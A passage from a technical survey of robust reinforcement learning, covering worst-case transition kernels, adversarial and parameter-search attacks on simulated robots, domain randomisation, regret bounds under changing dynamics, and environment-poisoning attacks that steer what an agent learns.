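Each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. V and d are the nominal values and visits, and V_b is the value the policy would have if b were its reward. The numerator is about 82, the straight-line estimate that was nearly twice the actual loss on the wet floor. The denominator is 1.90 and accounts for the steps the robot no longer takes once it has fallen. Dividing gives the correct loss of 43.1.

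The result also makes worst cases quick to compute. With S states and A actions, the work per update grows as S²A, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas with general-purpose optimisation over the same rectangular sets it grows as S⁴A or more. In the 2023 experiments, the updates ran about a hundred times faster than earlier robust updates.

But the theorem either allows negative probabilities or assumes a budget too small to produce them. If the adversary also applied the robot's k to the fallen state, the probability of getting up would drop from 0 to −0.01. The paper acknowledges that its sets may include "absurd models" and lead to needlessly cautious policies. If probabilities cannot be negative, the adversary can take probability only from next states that were already possible, so the direction may differ from state to state.

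### Committing to one kernel or adapting at every step

In the example with the stair and the sledge, the value of 49.9 assumes that the adversary picks one floor and keeps it for the whole run. An adversary who could change the floor between steps would make it slippery for each climb and sticky for each pull, lowering the value to 33.6. The rectangular set gives the same value because choosing the floor independently in every state gives the adversary the same power here as choosing it again at every step.

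Kim and Sreenath note that for any policy that depends only on the current state, a rectangular set contains one fixed kernel that is as bad as possible from every starting state. Further adaptation therefore brings no benefit. The choice between committing and adapting matters when the dynamics in different states are linked, for example by a single friction coefficient.

Many real changes are of the committed kind. A heavier load stays heavy for the whole trip, and a worn joint doesn't recover between steps. Gusts of wind and a hostile opponent are closer to the adaptive kind. Kim and Sreenath tested both kinds at once on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) carrying a load on a cable. The load's weight and the cable's length stayed fixed during an episode, while random forces changed at every step.

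An adversary's budget can also cover a whole run. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2025) uses conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction α of runs. This equals the lowest expected return an adversary can cause by making some runs up to 1/α times as likely. In the worst tenth of its runs on a dry floor, the walking robot falls within about 105 steps and earns an average return of 38. An adversary that can make any run up to ten times as likely can therefore cut the robot's expected return from 91 to 38. This adversary can use its whole budget on a few decisive moments, which a fixed limit on every step would prevent.

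### Searching when nobody knows the kernel

Designers of real machines usually have a simulator that can produce a next state on request, and they can use it to look for damaging changes even though they have no table of transition probabilities.

One way to find the most damaging changes is to train an opponent whose actions are disturbances and whose reward is the negative of the agent's. If the agent's policy is fixed, it is part of the opponent's environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the opponent. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues let such an opponent apply external forces to simulated robots, and alternated between training the robots' policies and the opponent's.

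An opponent can discover only the kinds of harm that its designers let it cause. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, point out that a policy that withstands one chosen kind of push may have no protection against other disturbances. Xiao and colleagues make a similar objection to the forces that Pinto and colleagues selected by hand. The opponent may also learn badly. For both reasons, its failure to find a damaging push is little evidence that the policy is robust, though any damaging push it does find proves that the policy has a weakness.

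In 2021, Schott and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation and uses the critic that many agents already have. The gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to the state shows which small displacement would lower that estimate fastest, so the attacker shifts the environment in that direction. This takes one gradient calculation, whereas the other approach requires training a second agent. However, the critic learned from the states the agent usually visits, and a successful attack moves the agent away from them, to where the critic's estimates are least reliable.

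A critic can also compare entire simulators. Kim and Sreenath start from the same states and actions in several simulators with different physical parameters, and use the critic to estimate the value of the next states. They weight each simulator in proportion to e^(−βh), where h is its average next-state value and a larger β puts more weight on the worst simulators. This is the exponential formula for the worst kernel under a KL budget, applied to a list of simulators.

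Foffano and colleagues use gradients to generate whole runs. They train a diffusion model, a network that generates data by gradually removing noise, to imitate the agent's runs. At each stage of noise removal, they nudge the run in the direction that lowers its predicted return. They limit the nudges so that no run becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. The method assumes that rewards and movements change smoothly with the state, and they acknowledge that it may give poor guidance where this assumption fails.

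### A search over masses and road surfaces

Xiao and colleagues searched directly for physical parameters that would lead a victim agent to a chosen bad state, such as a robot tipped over or a car off the road, at a chosen time. A second learning agent proposed the changes and earned a reward of one divided by the distance between the state the victim reached and the target state. The attacker could query the victim's policy but had no access to the network's structure or weights, and no parameter setting could differ from the original by more than 10%.

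Xiao and colleagues attacked the policies of two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, and of a car in the driving simulator TORCS. The robots had learned with DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, and the car with DQN. For comparison, Xiao and colleagues also tried random parameters within the same 10% limit.

| Task | Parameters the attacker could change | Distance to target, random search | Distance to target, learned search |
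|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 32 values for body mass and inertia | 7.91 | 5.76 |
| Hopper | 20 values for body mass and inertia | 1.89 | 0.0017 |
| TORCS | 10 values for road friction and bumps | 25.02 | 22.75 |

On Hopper, the learned search reached the target almost exactly. It came 27% closer than random search on HalfCheetah and only 9% closer on TORCS, with most of the distance remaining in both cases. The distances are in different units for each task, so they can't be compared to find which victim was easiest to steer. Xiao and colleagues took each target from a run of the same agent under abnormal dynamics. This favoured the attacker somewhat, because some change in the physics was already known to produce the target.

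Xiao and colleagues scored this attack by distance to the target, not lost return. They report that their agents tended to fail under the altered dynamics, and they support this with sequences of images. They measured returns for their attacks on observations, which could reduce the TORCS score from 571 to about 6, but they made no such comparison for the changes in mass and friction. The experiment is good evidence that a modest change in parameters can steer one robot to a chosen state, but it doesn't measure how much performance a 10% budget can destroy.

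### Which physical quantities matter

Parameter sweeps address that question more directly. An experimenter changes one quantity in steps, keeps the policy fixed, and records the return at each setting. Kim and Sreenath did this for mass, inertia, friction and motor torque in four simulated walking and running robots, varying each from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value. The returns of ordinary PPO policies collapsed below 0.8 or above 1.2 times nominal.

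Friction had the most regular effect. Raising it above the nominal level made no difference to any of the four robots, and only too little friction did damage. This is probably because a foot that already grips the ground gains nothing from more grip. The damage from a 30% change in friction therefore depends on whether friction rises or falls.

Changes in mass did more damage in some tasks than in others. Foffano and colleagues varied the masses in a task where a cart balances a pole, and found that a much heavier cart pushed most of the policies they tested towards failure. By contrast, *Success in Humanoid Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observation* (2025) describes a humanoid policy that coped with a 50% increase or decrease in the mass of any body part, though the test changed only one part at a time and the policy had trained with varying upper-arm masses.

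The attack on Hopper suggests that changes in body mass can do damage, although they appeared harmless on the humanoid. A search over all of Hopper's masses and inertias together reached its target without changing them by more than 10%. The two robots and their training differ too much for a direct comparison, but a sweep of one quantity at a time cannot rule out damage from a combination. For example, a wet patch and a drifting joint can each be harmless alone but do damage together.

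The quadrotor test shows how large the combined effect can be. Kim and Sreenath trained policies with loads of up to 0.25 kg on cables of up to half a metre, then tested them with 0.5 kg on a one-metre cable and twice the range of random forces. The PPO policy crashed in 8 of 20 test flights. In the flights it completed, its average tracking error was 18.2 cm, compared with 7.5 cm under training conditions. Because the load, cable and forces changed together, the test doesn't show which did the most harm.

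A smaller change can do more damage than a bigger one. In one of Kim and Sreenath's sweeps, a policy they had trained for robustness got more reward with inertia at 50% of its nominal value than at 60%. They suggest that training had concentrated on the harder settings. An attacker who assumes the most extreme setting does the most damage could therefore miss the worst one.

The same parameter change can also leave one policy unharmed and make another fail. *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026) tested four controllers for a cart-pushing robot under changes in floor friction, robot mass, cart mass and wheel damping, with 50 trials for each parameter. A controller passed if it stayed upright in at least 30% of trials and kept its average speed error to 0.5 or less. Two controllers failed at every setting of every parameter, while the one trained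 by partial imitation of recorded motion did best throughout. How a controller was trained mattered more than which parameter changed. Foffano and colleagues found that some policies did worse under altered physics after 3 million training steps than after 1.5 million, which they attribute to overfitting to the original environment.

No ranking of physical quantities by how much damage their changes do holds across these tasks. The closest thing to a general rule is that reducing friction hurts walking robots more than increasing it. Kim and Sreenath found Hopper the most sensitive of their four simulated robots, which makes sense because it has only one leg and can't catch itself with another. But that is one study, and the ranking might change with a different policy.

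A universal ranking of changes by the damage they do would be surprising, because physical parameters share no common scale and a change does harm only if the policy encounters it. For example, a cart's weight can affect whether a policy keeps a pole balanced on it, but is irrelevant to a robot that never touches a cart.

### Are the worst cases physically possible?

Engineers have good reason to distrust some of these adversaries. An adversary with a total variation budget can, with probability 0.01, move a walking robot to the bottom of a staircase in another room. Preparing for that would waste effort and make the robot overly cautious. Engineers could fairly ignore worst-case analysis if it covered only such kernels.

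Limiting the adversary to a few physical parameters removes the impossible jumps. But a parameter such as friction then has the same value in every state, so the uncertainty sets are not rectangular and robust value iteration no longer gives an exact answer. A grid search can replace it when there are few parameters. Kim and Sreenath's eleven settings for each of four quantities would make 14,641 combinations if tested jointly, which is feasible with a fast simulator. With eleven settings for each of the 32 values in the HalfCheetah attack, there would be about 2 × 10³³ combinations, so the attacker has to rely on a learned search, which may miss the worst case. A grid search can also miss the worst case if it lies between two settings.

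Parameters cover only what the simulator includes, so Queeney and colleagues instead limit the change in the next state itself, with larger moves using up more of the adversary's limit. They measure the change with an optimal transport cost, which generalises Wasserstein distance by letting the user choose almost any cost function for moving probability from one state to another. If the function assigns the same cost to every move, regardless of distance, the result is total variation distance.

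In their experiments, the price depends on how much each coordinate of the state would normally change during the step:

cost = average over coordinates of ( actual change / nominal change − 1 )²

If the state has one coordinate and the budget is 0.01, the adversary can make every movement 10% larger than usual, since 0.1² = 0.01. A jump of a hundred times the usual distance would use 99², or 9,801, so the adversary could make one only about once in a million steps. Jumps this large are still allowed, but so rarely that they hardly affect the result.

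Queeney and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the worst kernel in such a set can be obtained by shifting each next state that the nominal environment produces. An algorithm can therefore collect ordinary experience and compute the damaging shifts afterwards, without disturbing a real machine. The method also works when the nominal environment is deterministic, unlike a KL budget, which cannot create new outcomes.

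The way the size of a change is measured can also cause problems. The formula above rules out any change to a coordinate that would not normally move during a step, so the set leaves out a sideways shove to a robot walking perfectly straight. A small displacement may also be physically impossible, for example if it stretches a rigid leg, and a change that the formula scores as small can still tip the robot over.

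Requiring changes to be physically plausible rules out some attacks, but the rest can still do harm. The Hopper attack kept masses and inertias within 10% of their ordinary values and still put the robot almost exactly where the attacker wanted it. Doing this to a real robot, though, would mean adjusting the weight of several body parts separately and getting the combination right, which is much harder than spilling water on the floor.

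## What altered dynamics do to learning

If the dynamics shift after a policy has finished training, its return drops for as long as the shift lasts. An agent that is still learning can adapt to the new dynamics, but it may keep the behavior it learned after the dynamics change again and that behavior no longer fits. An attacker can exploit this to teach an agent a particular policy. Shifts that no attacker controls also affect learning, and knowing the best policy for each transition kernel is not enough to predict how.

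### Changed dynamics change the training data

A shift during training can change which policy is best, as when the walking robot learns to walk slowly because its floor is wet. It also changes what the agent practises. Suppose the robot has to open a door 500 steps away, and each training run ends when it falls. If it walks fast, it reaches the door in 61% of runs on the dry floor (0.999⁵⁰⁰) but only 0.4% on the wet one. In a thousand runs, it practises opening the door about 600 times on the dry floor and about four times on the wet one. The door works the same way on both floors, but a robot trained on the wet floor will probably be bad at opening it.

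Training in an easy environment can also leave an agent unprepared for a harder one. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls one form of this problem the "curse of support shift". In its example, the training kernel always keeps the agent in a good state, while the worst kernel in the uncertainty set can send it to a bad one. The agent never visits the bad state during training, so it can't learn what to do there. The paper proves that every algorithm then keeps losing return at a constant rate relative to the best robust policy, however long it trains. This result applies to agents that learn only from their own runs. A simulator that can start the agent in the bad state avoids this problem.

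### Training without the noise of the test

The obvious remedy is to train under the conditions of the test. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found cases where this made agents worse. They built small grid versions of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout, listed every possible state, and computed the transition kernel exactly. They then added noise to it:

P_noisy(s′|s,a) = ( |S| P(s′|s,a) + δ(s′) ) / ( |S| + Σ δ )

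Here |S| is the number of states, and δ(s′) is drawn for each next state from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the low-noise setting or 0.5 in the high-noise setting. Bono and colleagues drew new noise before each game. The noise allows jumps that the rules of the game forbid. The formula can produce negative probabilities. If we count those as zero, the noise moves about 4% of the probability to forbidden jumps in the low-noise setting and about 17% in the high-noise setting.

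Bono and colleagues compared two agents in each noisy game, one trained with the noise and one trained without it. They covered 60 environments, including some where the ghosts or the computer's paddle followed different rules. The agents learned with Q-learning or SARSA, two older methods that store an estimated return for every state and action in a table. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the reported scores are averages over 500 agents.

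In several environments from all three games, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy games than agents trained in them. On one PacMan grid, this held at both noise levels, with both learning methods and with two ways of exploring. Something similar happened with more meaningful changes. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. Bono and colleagues compare this to learning tennis indoors, where there is no wind to distract a beginner from the basics. In at least one PacMan environment, however, the noise-free agent did worse. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but with 500 agents on each side, even a small difference can be significant.

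They attribute the difference to exploration. Where the noise-free agent did better, both agents had tried nearly the same actions in the same states, but where it did worse, many state-action pairs had been tried by only one agent. This explains why training without noise might do no harm, but not why it would help. It probably helps because noise slows learning. If a good move sometimes leads to a random disaster, an agent needs more games to recognise it as good. With enough games, an agent that trains in the test conditions should catch up, although Bono and colleagues report that the gap remained when scores levelled off at 1,000 games.

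The correlations they report don't support the explanation as written. They found a correlation of 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong between the share of combinations that only one agent had tried and the "reward gap". They define the reward gap as the noise-free agent's score minus the other agent's, so a positive correlation would mean that the noise-free agent gained more when the two had explored differently, which contradicts their group averages. The definition may have its sign reversed, but the correlations are modest either way.

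A longer version of the paper, *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024), reports the same pattern for 50 DQN agents that trained for 10,000 games of PacMan. The effect is therefore less likely to be peculiar to learning with tables. But the study did not test anything like a walking robot, whose states are impossible to list in full.

### Adversaries that are too strong or too weak

Random noise rarely finds an agent's weaknesses, so engineers sometimes train agents against an adversary that looks for them, but the adversary's strength is hard to choose. Suppose a robot has to take ten steps across a narrow bridge and earns a reward only on the far side, while an adversary tries to push it off. If each step carries a 50% chance of a fall, the robot gets across about once in a thousand attempts, so it almost never receives the reward it needs to learn which steps were good. If the chance is 0.1%,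 the robot gets across 99% of the time and learns little about keeping its balance, because its experience is almost the same as without the adversary.

No single attack strength suits the whole environment, because a push that is fatal on the bridge may be harmless in a field. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, also uses a bridge to make this point. Strong attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to take another route if there is one, but otherwise strong attacks on the bridge make the task impossible even for a perfect agent.

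Their solution is to limit how much of the achievable return an attack may destroy. Let Q(s,a) be the expected return after taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible. An attack is α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

Q_attack(s,a) ≥ Q_worst(s,a) + α ( Q_nominal(s,a) − Q_worst(s,a) )

where each Q assumes an agent that has adapted perfectly to those conditions. With α = 0 the adversary can use any attack in the uncertainty set, and with α = 1 it can't reduce the achievable return at all. For the walking robot, fast walking is worth 91.0 on the dry floor and 47.9 on the wet one. If the wet floor is the worst case, α = 0.6 means that the attack has to leave at least 73.8 points within reach. The adversary could then raise the probability of a fall from 0.001 to about 0.0036, but not to 0.011.

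The value of α also determines when the agent should give up a good route for a safer one. Roughly, it should switch if the worst-case gain is more than α/(1 − α) times the nominal loss. With α = 0.6, a detour that loses 10 points under nominal conditions has to gain more than 15 in the worst case. If the worst case destroys all reward everywhere, no route is safer than another, so the agent should keep its nominal route and learn only to recover from disturbances along it.

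The perfectly adapted policy is unknown for agents with neural networks, so Schott and colleagues substitute a slowly updated copy of the agent. At each step, an existing attack method sets the direction of the disturbance. A critic then estimates the return at 40 different strengths, and the algorithm finds the largest strength that still satisfies the condition. The strength it applies is random, but stays below this limit 99% of the time and averages about a fifth of it, so the agent mostly faces mild attacks and occasionally a strong one.

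They tested the method on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, starting from a SAC policy and training it for another 30 million steps. Agents trained against a fixed attack strength did well at that strength and worse at others. Training with random strengths protected agents against a wider range of attacks, but training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns in the main comparison, both without an attack and at every attack strength. Values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 all worked fairly well.

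However, these experiments used false observations, with three training runs per setting. The only test with altered dynamics was in a small grid world, where ordinary robust value iteration produced an agent so cautious that it avoided the path to the goal, while the version with α = 0.3 reached the goal. The argument for adjusting the strength applies to dynamics attacks too, perhaps more strongly, but there is still no evidence that it helps a robot cope with them.

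### How widely to randomise

Domain randomisation varies the simulator at random instead of using an adversary, but engineers still have to choose how widely to vary it. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested this choice with PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. They trained each method on 18 simulated control tasks, without randomisation and with four ranges of it. The table gives some of the ranges as multiples of the nominal value.

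| Setting | Body mass | Friction | Limb length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow training | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate training | 0.80–1.20 | 0.60–1.40 | 0.90–1.10 |
| Broad training | 0.70–1.30 | 0.50–1.50 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive training | 0.50–1.80 | 0.30–2.00 | 0.80–1.20 |
| Test near nominal | 0.85–1.15 | 0.70–1.30 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Shifted test | 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 | 0.50–0.70 or 1.30–1.50 | 0.85–0.95 or 1.05–1.15 |

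Each of the two tests used 15 fixed environments, with ten runs in each. All three methods could benefit from randomisation, and none benefited consistently more than the others. For example, SAC improved a lot on two walking and standing tasks, while all three methods did well with narrow randomisation on a task where a robot finger spins an object.

Training on a wider range of conditions did not reliably help. In the shifted test, broad and extensive training covered all the test conditions but often did no better than narrow or moderate training. On the finger task, narrow training worked well even though the shifted conditions lay outside its range. Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wider range gives the agent a harder problem and less practice with each version of it. This fits the results from the noisy games, where agents sometimes did better after practicing under easier conditions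 than under the test conditions.

PPO is the usual choice for training with domain randomisation. The study found no sign that the alternatives handle randomisation badly, so speed is a likelier reason for PPO's popularity. PPO needed more experience than SAC or TD-MPC2, but it ran 2,048 simulations at once and often reached a good policy sooner. SAC and TD-MPC2 used their standard setups, without such parallel simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how fast they could be.

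Hamed and colleagues used only the best of several training runs in their tests under changed dynamics, so their results show what each method can achieve but not how often training fails. If wide randomisation makes training less reliable, this choice would hide it. All of the tests took place in simulation.

### Kernels that change in every episode

Domain randomisation draws its kernels from a fixed distribution, so an agent can learn what to expect. An adversary could instead choose a different kernel for every episode, in any order. Theorists measure how well an agent learns in this setting by its regret over T episodes:

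regret = Σₜ [ R(π*, Pₜ) − R(πₜ, Pₜ) ]

Here Pₜ is the kernel in episode t, πₜ is the agent's policy in that episode, and π* is the single policy that would have done best over the whole sequence. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and it means the agent's average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. Regret does not include the best-policy loss. If the adversary floods every floor, π* also earns less, so an agent can have no regret and still earn very little.

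If the kernel stays fixed, an algorithm can limit regret to √T growth even when an adversary chooses the rewards. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) extended this to changing kernels, with a bound that grows as √T + C, where C measures the total change. To calculate C, take the largest difference over all states and actions between each episode's kernel and a reference kernel at each step, then add these differences across all steps and episodes. Each difference is twice the total variation distance, and the reference is the kernel that makes the total smallest. The algorithm estimates the kernel from experience and allows a wider margin of error when C is larger. A further construction removes the need to know C in advance.

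This is a good guarantee if changes are rare or shrink over time. But suppose the robot's floor alternates between dry and wet episodes of 100 steps each. The best reference lies halfway between the two floors, so each step adds 2 × 0.005 to C, or 1 per episode. C then equals T, and the bound allows the robot to lose a constant amount in every episode. The robot might do much better, but the bound can't guarantee it.

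### Why memory helps

*Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proved that sublinear regret is possible even if an adversary can change the transition kernel arbitrarily in every episode. The proof requires letting the policy depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode.

One example uses two kernels over five episodes. One kernel takes the agent through a state marked with a star, and the other through a state marked with a circle. Both then lead to the same state, where the correct action is 0 if the agent came through the star and 1 if it came through the circle. A policy that sees only the current state has to pick one action for both cases and is wrong in two of the five episodes, while a policy that remembers the route is correct in all five.

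The earlier steps are evidence of which kernel the adversary chose for the episode, so this memory is useful, as it would not be with a fixed kernel. Similarly, a robot that has already skidded twice has reason to slow down, even if it is now standing as firmly as before.

The example also shows why estimating the kernel fails. An average of the two kernels records how often each transition happens, but loses the information about which ones happen together. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues therefore never estimates a kernel. It repeats these steps:

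1. Run the current policy for one episode and record the states, actions and total loss.
2. Divide the loss by the probability that the policy would choose those actions in those situations.
3. Add the result to a running total for that exact sequence of states and actions.
4. Choose a new policy with a low estimated total loss, plus a penalty that discourages abrupt changes.

The division in step 2 corrects for how often the policy tries each sequence of actions. If the policy had a one in eight chance of choosing a sequence, its loss is multiplied by eight, which gives the right average whatever the kernel was. The algorithm also adds a small constant to the probability so that very unlikely sequences do not produce enormous numbers.

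### The cost of learning against an unrestricted adversary

With S possible states and A possible actions at each of H steps, the regret is at most about

√( (SA)ᴴ T )

up to logarithmic factors. The number of steps is in the exponent, which makes the guarantee almost useless for long tasks. Even with two states, two actions and ten steps, (SA)ᴴ is about a million. Wang and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better against every adversary. Until T exceeds 4(SA)ᴴ log T, some adversary can make regret grow roughly in proportion to T. That takes about 76 million episodes in the ten-step example, and around 10⁶³ with a hundred steps.

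Regret can grow exponentially with the length of the episode because the right action may be different after every possible history. An adversary can arrange the kernels so that success depends on choosing correctly after each history, and what the agent learns from one may be of little use in the others. Jin and colleagues had described sublinear regret under adversarial kernels as impossible, but the result they relied on ruled it out only for algorithms whose regret does not grow exponentially with episode length, and Wang and colleagues allow that growth.

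They acknowledge that their algorithm may have little practical use when data are scarce, and hope that quantum computers and other advances will make it more widely applicable. Faster computers would help with the calculations, which involve a running total for every possible sequence, but would not change the lower bound on the number of episodes.

Restricting the adversary helps far more. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, assume that it can change the kernel at only Λ of the H steps, such as when a message passes through one vulnerable router in a network. Their regret bound is approximately

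H √( S^(2Λ+1) A^(Λ+1) T )

so only the number of vulnerable steps is in the exponent. With two states, two actions and one vulnerable step in a hundred, this comes to 100√(32T). If constants and logarithms are ignored, that is less than the largest possible regret, 100T, after just 32 episodes.

The bound that uses total change gives no such guarantee, because a large change at the same step in every episode is enough to make C grow in proportion to T. The algorithm must be told which steps are vulnerable. Schlisselberg and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need this information, whose regret grows as T^(2/3), faster than √T but still sublinear. Both guarantees hold however much the adversary changes the kernel at the vulnerable steps, so small changes that the learner can't confine to a few steps can do more harm than these totals of change suggest.

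## Steering what an agent learns by changing its training environment

In environment poisoning, an attacker changes the dynamics during training to make the agent learn a specific target policy and keep following it after the attack ends. The adversary in a regret bound can change the dynamics in any way, but isn't trying to produce a particular behaviour.

A small change to the training environment may be enough to steer what an agent learns. Suppose a saboteur wants the robot to walk slowly. During training, the saboteur makes the floor slightly slippery, raising q from 0.001 to just above 0.0067, or about one fall in 150 fast steps. Slow walking is now the best policy, so the robot learns it and still walks slowly when it starts work on a dry floor. The transfer loss is 31 points, but the owner may not notice, because slow walking earns 60 points on either floor.

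### The cheapest change that makes a policy optimal

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker knows the nominal kernel P and has a target policy π†. The task is to find the poisoned kernel P̂ that solves

minimise ‖P̂ − P‖ subject to R(π†, P̂) ≥ R(π, P̂) + ε for every other policy π

The margin ε makes the target policy clearly better than the alternatives, because a learner might settle on either of two nearly tied policies. To measure the size of the change, ‖P̂ − P‖, the attacker adds up the absolute changes in probability for each state and action, then combines these totals, for example by taking their maximum or sum. Another constraint prevents the attacker from cutting any probability below a small fraction of its original value. In this paper, R is the average reward per step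 over an endless run. A longer version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), also covers discounted rewards and attackers who change rewards and dynamics together.

Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to compare the target policy only with policies that differ from it in a single state. With ten states and four actions, there are 30 such policies, out of more than a million deterministic ones.

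The attacker therefore has to make each unwanted action slightly worse than the target action in the same state. Let V† be the value of each state under the target policy. If the agent takes an unwanted action a once and then follows the target policy, it can expect

r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a)V†(s′)

The attacker can lower this by applying the worst single-state change under a total variation budget only to the actions that the agent should learn to avoid. This change moves probability from the next states with the highest V† to the one with the lowest.

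For the robot, one fast step followed by slow walking is worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.999 × 60 = 60.34 on the dry floor. The attacker has to remove only 0.34 points to bring this down to 60, the value of always walking slowly, even though always walking fast is worth 31 points more than that. Each unit of probability moved from upright to fallen removes 59.4 points, so moving 0.0057 is enough. To make slow walking better by 5 points, the attacker would have to move 0.0073.

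An attacker who controls the rewards could instead cut the reward for a fast step from 1 to just under 0.66. In their experiments with joint attacks, Rakhsha and colleagues gave a one-unit change in reward three times the weight of a one-unit change in probability. With those weights, the reward attack on the robot would be about 90 times as large a change as the slippery floor. The weights are arbitrary, but the example shows why dynamics can be an efficient target when a single transition determines much of the future reward. In the experiments, attacking rewards and dynamics together could require a much smaller weighted change than attacking either alone.

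### Targets that changed dynamics cannot teach

An attacker who can change rewards can always make the target policy optimal, but changing only the dynamics may not be enough. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of an environment where every action in every state earns nearly the same reward. All policies then have nearly the same average reward whatever the transitions are, so no change to the dynamics can make the target policy better than the others by a large margin.

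A target can also be impossible because it earns too little. Suppose the saboteur wants the robot to stand still, which earns nothing. The robot gets 1 point for its first fast step even if every fast step ends in a fall, so walking fast always earns more than standing still.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that an attack on the dynamics is possible if the target action has a large enough advantage wherever an unwanted action needs to become worse. The target action can have this advantage because it earns more immediate reward, or because it leads to states that are much better than the worst state in the environment. In the second case, the attacker can redirect the unwanted action towards that worst state. The advantage has to be larger if the attacker wants a wider margin, or if the target policy takes a long time to get from one state to another.

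They tested this on a chain of four states, where the agent chooses to move left or right. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the agent to a random state. The attacker wanted the agent always to move right. With average rewards, attacks on the dynamics alone became impossible at margins above 0.85. With discounted rewards, which the longer paper tested, the limit was 0.75. Attacks on the rewards were possible at every margin tested, but required larger changes as the margin grew.

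The cost of a feasible attack depends on the same quantities and on how much worse the target action was originally. Rakhsha and colleagues also prove a minimum cost, but it is too low to reassure a defender. It is proportional to κα/2, where κ is the smallest fraction of its original value to which the attacker may reduce a transition probability, and α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. In the four-state chain, κ is 0.0001 and α is 0.1, so κα/2 is only 0.000005.

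### Why good learners are easy to steer

So far, the victim has been an offline planner, which receives a complete model of the environment and computes the best policy for it. The attacker therefore needs to alter the model only once. An online learner discovers the environment by acting in it, so the attacker has to interfere while the agent learns, by drawing each next state from the poisoned kernel.

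If the poisoned kernel changes the outcomes of the target policy's own actions, the attacker has to keep interfering even after the agent has learned that policy. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore also consider attacks that change only the outcomes of unwanted actions, so the attacker doesn't interfere on steps where the agent follows the target policy. These attacks are also easier to compute, because the problem splits into a small convex problem for each unwanted action in each state. For a chain of 100 states, they solved the restricted problem in 1.2 seconds, compared with 157 seconds for the unrestricted one. However, attacking an offline planner under this restriction can require considerably larger changes to the kernel.

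An online learner with low regret soon finds the best policy in its environment, and in the poisoned environment this is the attacker's target. For average rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues prove that over T steps

expected share of steps off target ≤ μ( expected regret + 2‖V†‖ ) / (εT)

Regret and V† are both computed in the poisoned environment. V† is measured relative to the average reward, and ‖V†‖ is its largest absolute value. The factor μ is at most 1 and depends on how often the agent visits the states where it might deviate. If regret grows as √T, training a hundred times longer lowers the bound on the share of wrong actions about tenfold. The attacker's average cost also falls.

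In the longer paper's experiments, the attack worked on both UCRL, which guarantees low regret, and Q-learning. The average cost and the share of unwanted actions kept falling with UCRL but levelled off with Q-learning, which kept trying random actions at a constant rate. The attacker didn't know which algorithm the agent used. However, the two test environments had only four and nine states.

### Responding to the victim's progress

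Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker set every transition probability separately, but a real attacker is more likely to control a few physical parameters. The right setting may also change as the agent learns. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, therefore trained an attacker that repeats four steps:

1. Observe the victim's current policy.
2. Change the physical parameters of the environment.
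3. Let the victim train there for a fixed time.
4. Measure how close the victim is to the target policy and how much the environment has changed.

This is a two-level decision problem. At the lower level, the victim learns to act in its environment. At the upper level, the attacker acts on an environment made up of the victim and the victim's environment. The attacker's state consists of the victim's policy and the changes made so far to the victim's environment, its actions are further changes, and its transition kernel describes how the victim learns. The attacker can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning, in this case DQN or TD3.

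The attacker tries to minimise the KL divergence between what the victim is doing in the poisoned environment and what it would do if it followed the target policy in the original one. Since the probability of a next state and next action is the product of their probabilities, this cost splits into two parts:

cost = average KL(P̂‖P) + average KL(π‖π†)

The averages are over what the victim encounters. The first part penalises changes to the dynamics, and the second penalises departures from the target policy. Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *Should Importance of an Attack's Future be Determined by its Current Success?* that adding the two together hides a choice between accuracy and smaller changes to the environment. An accurate attack that changes the environment moderately can get the same score as a less accurate attack that changes it slightly.

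Xu and colleagues tested the attack in a small grid world with hills, where the chance of moving to a neighbouring cell depends on the difference in height. The victim had to reach a goal, while the attacker changed the heights to make it take a different route. A second version had flat ground and two goals, and the attacker tried to make the victim choose the goal it would not normally visit. The success rate is the percentage of states chosen by the attacker in which the victim takes the action the attacker wants.

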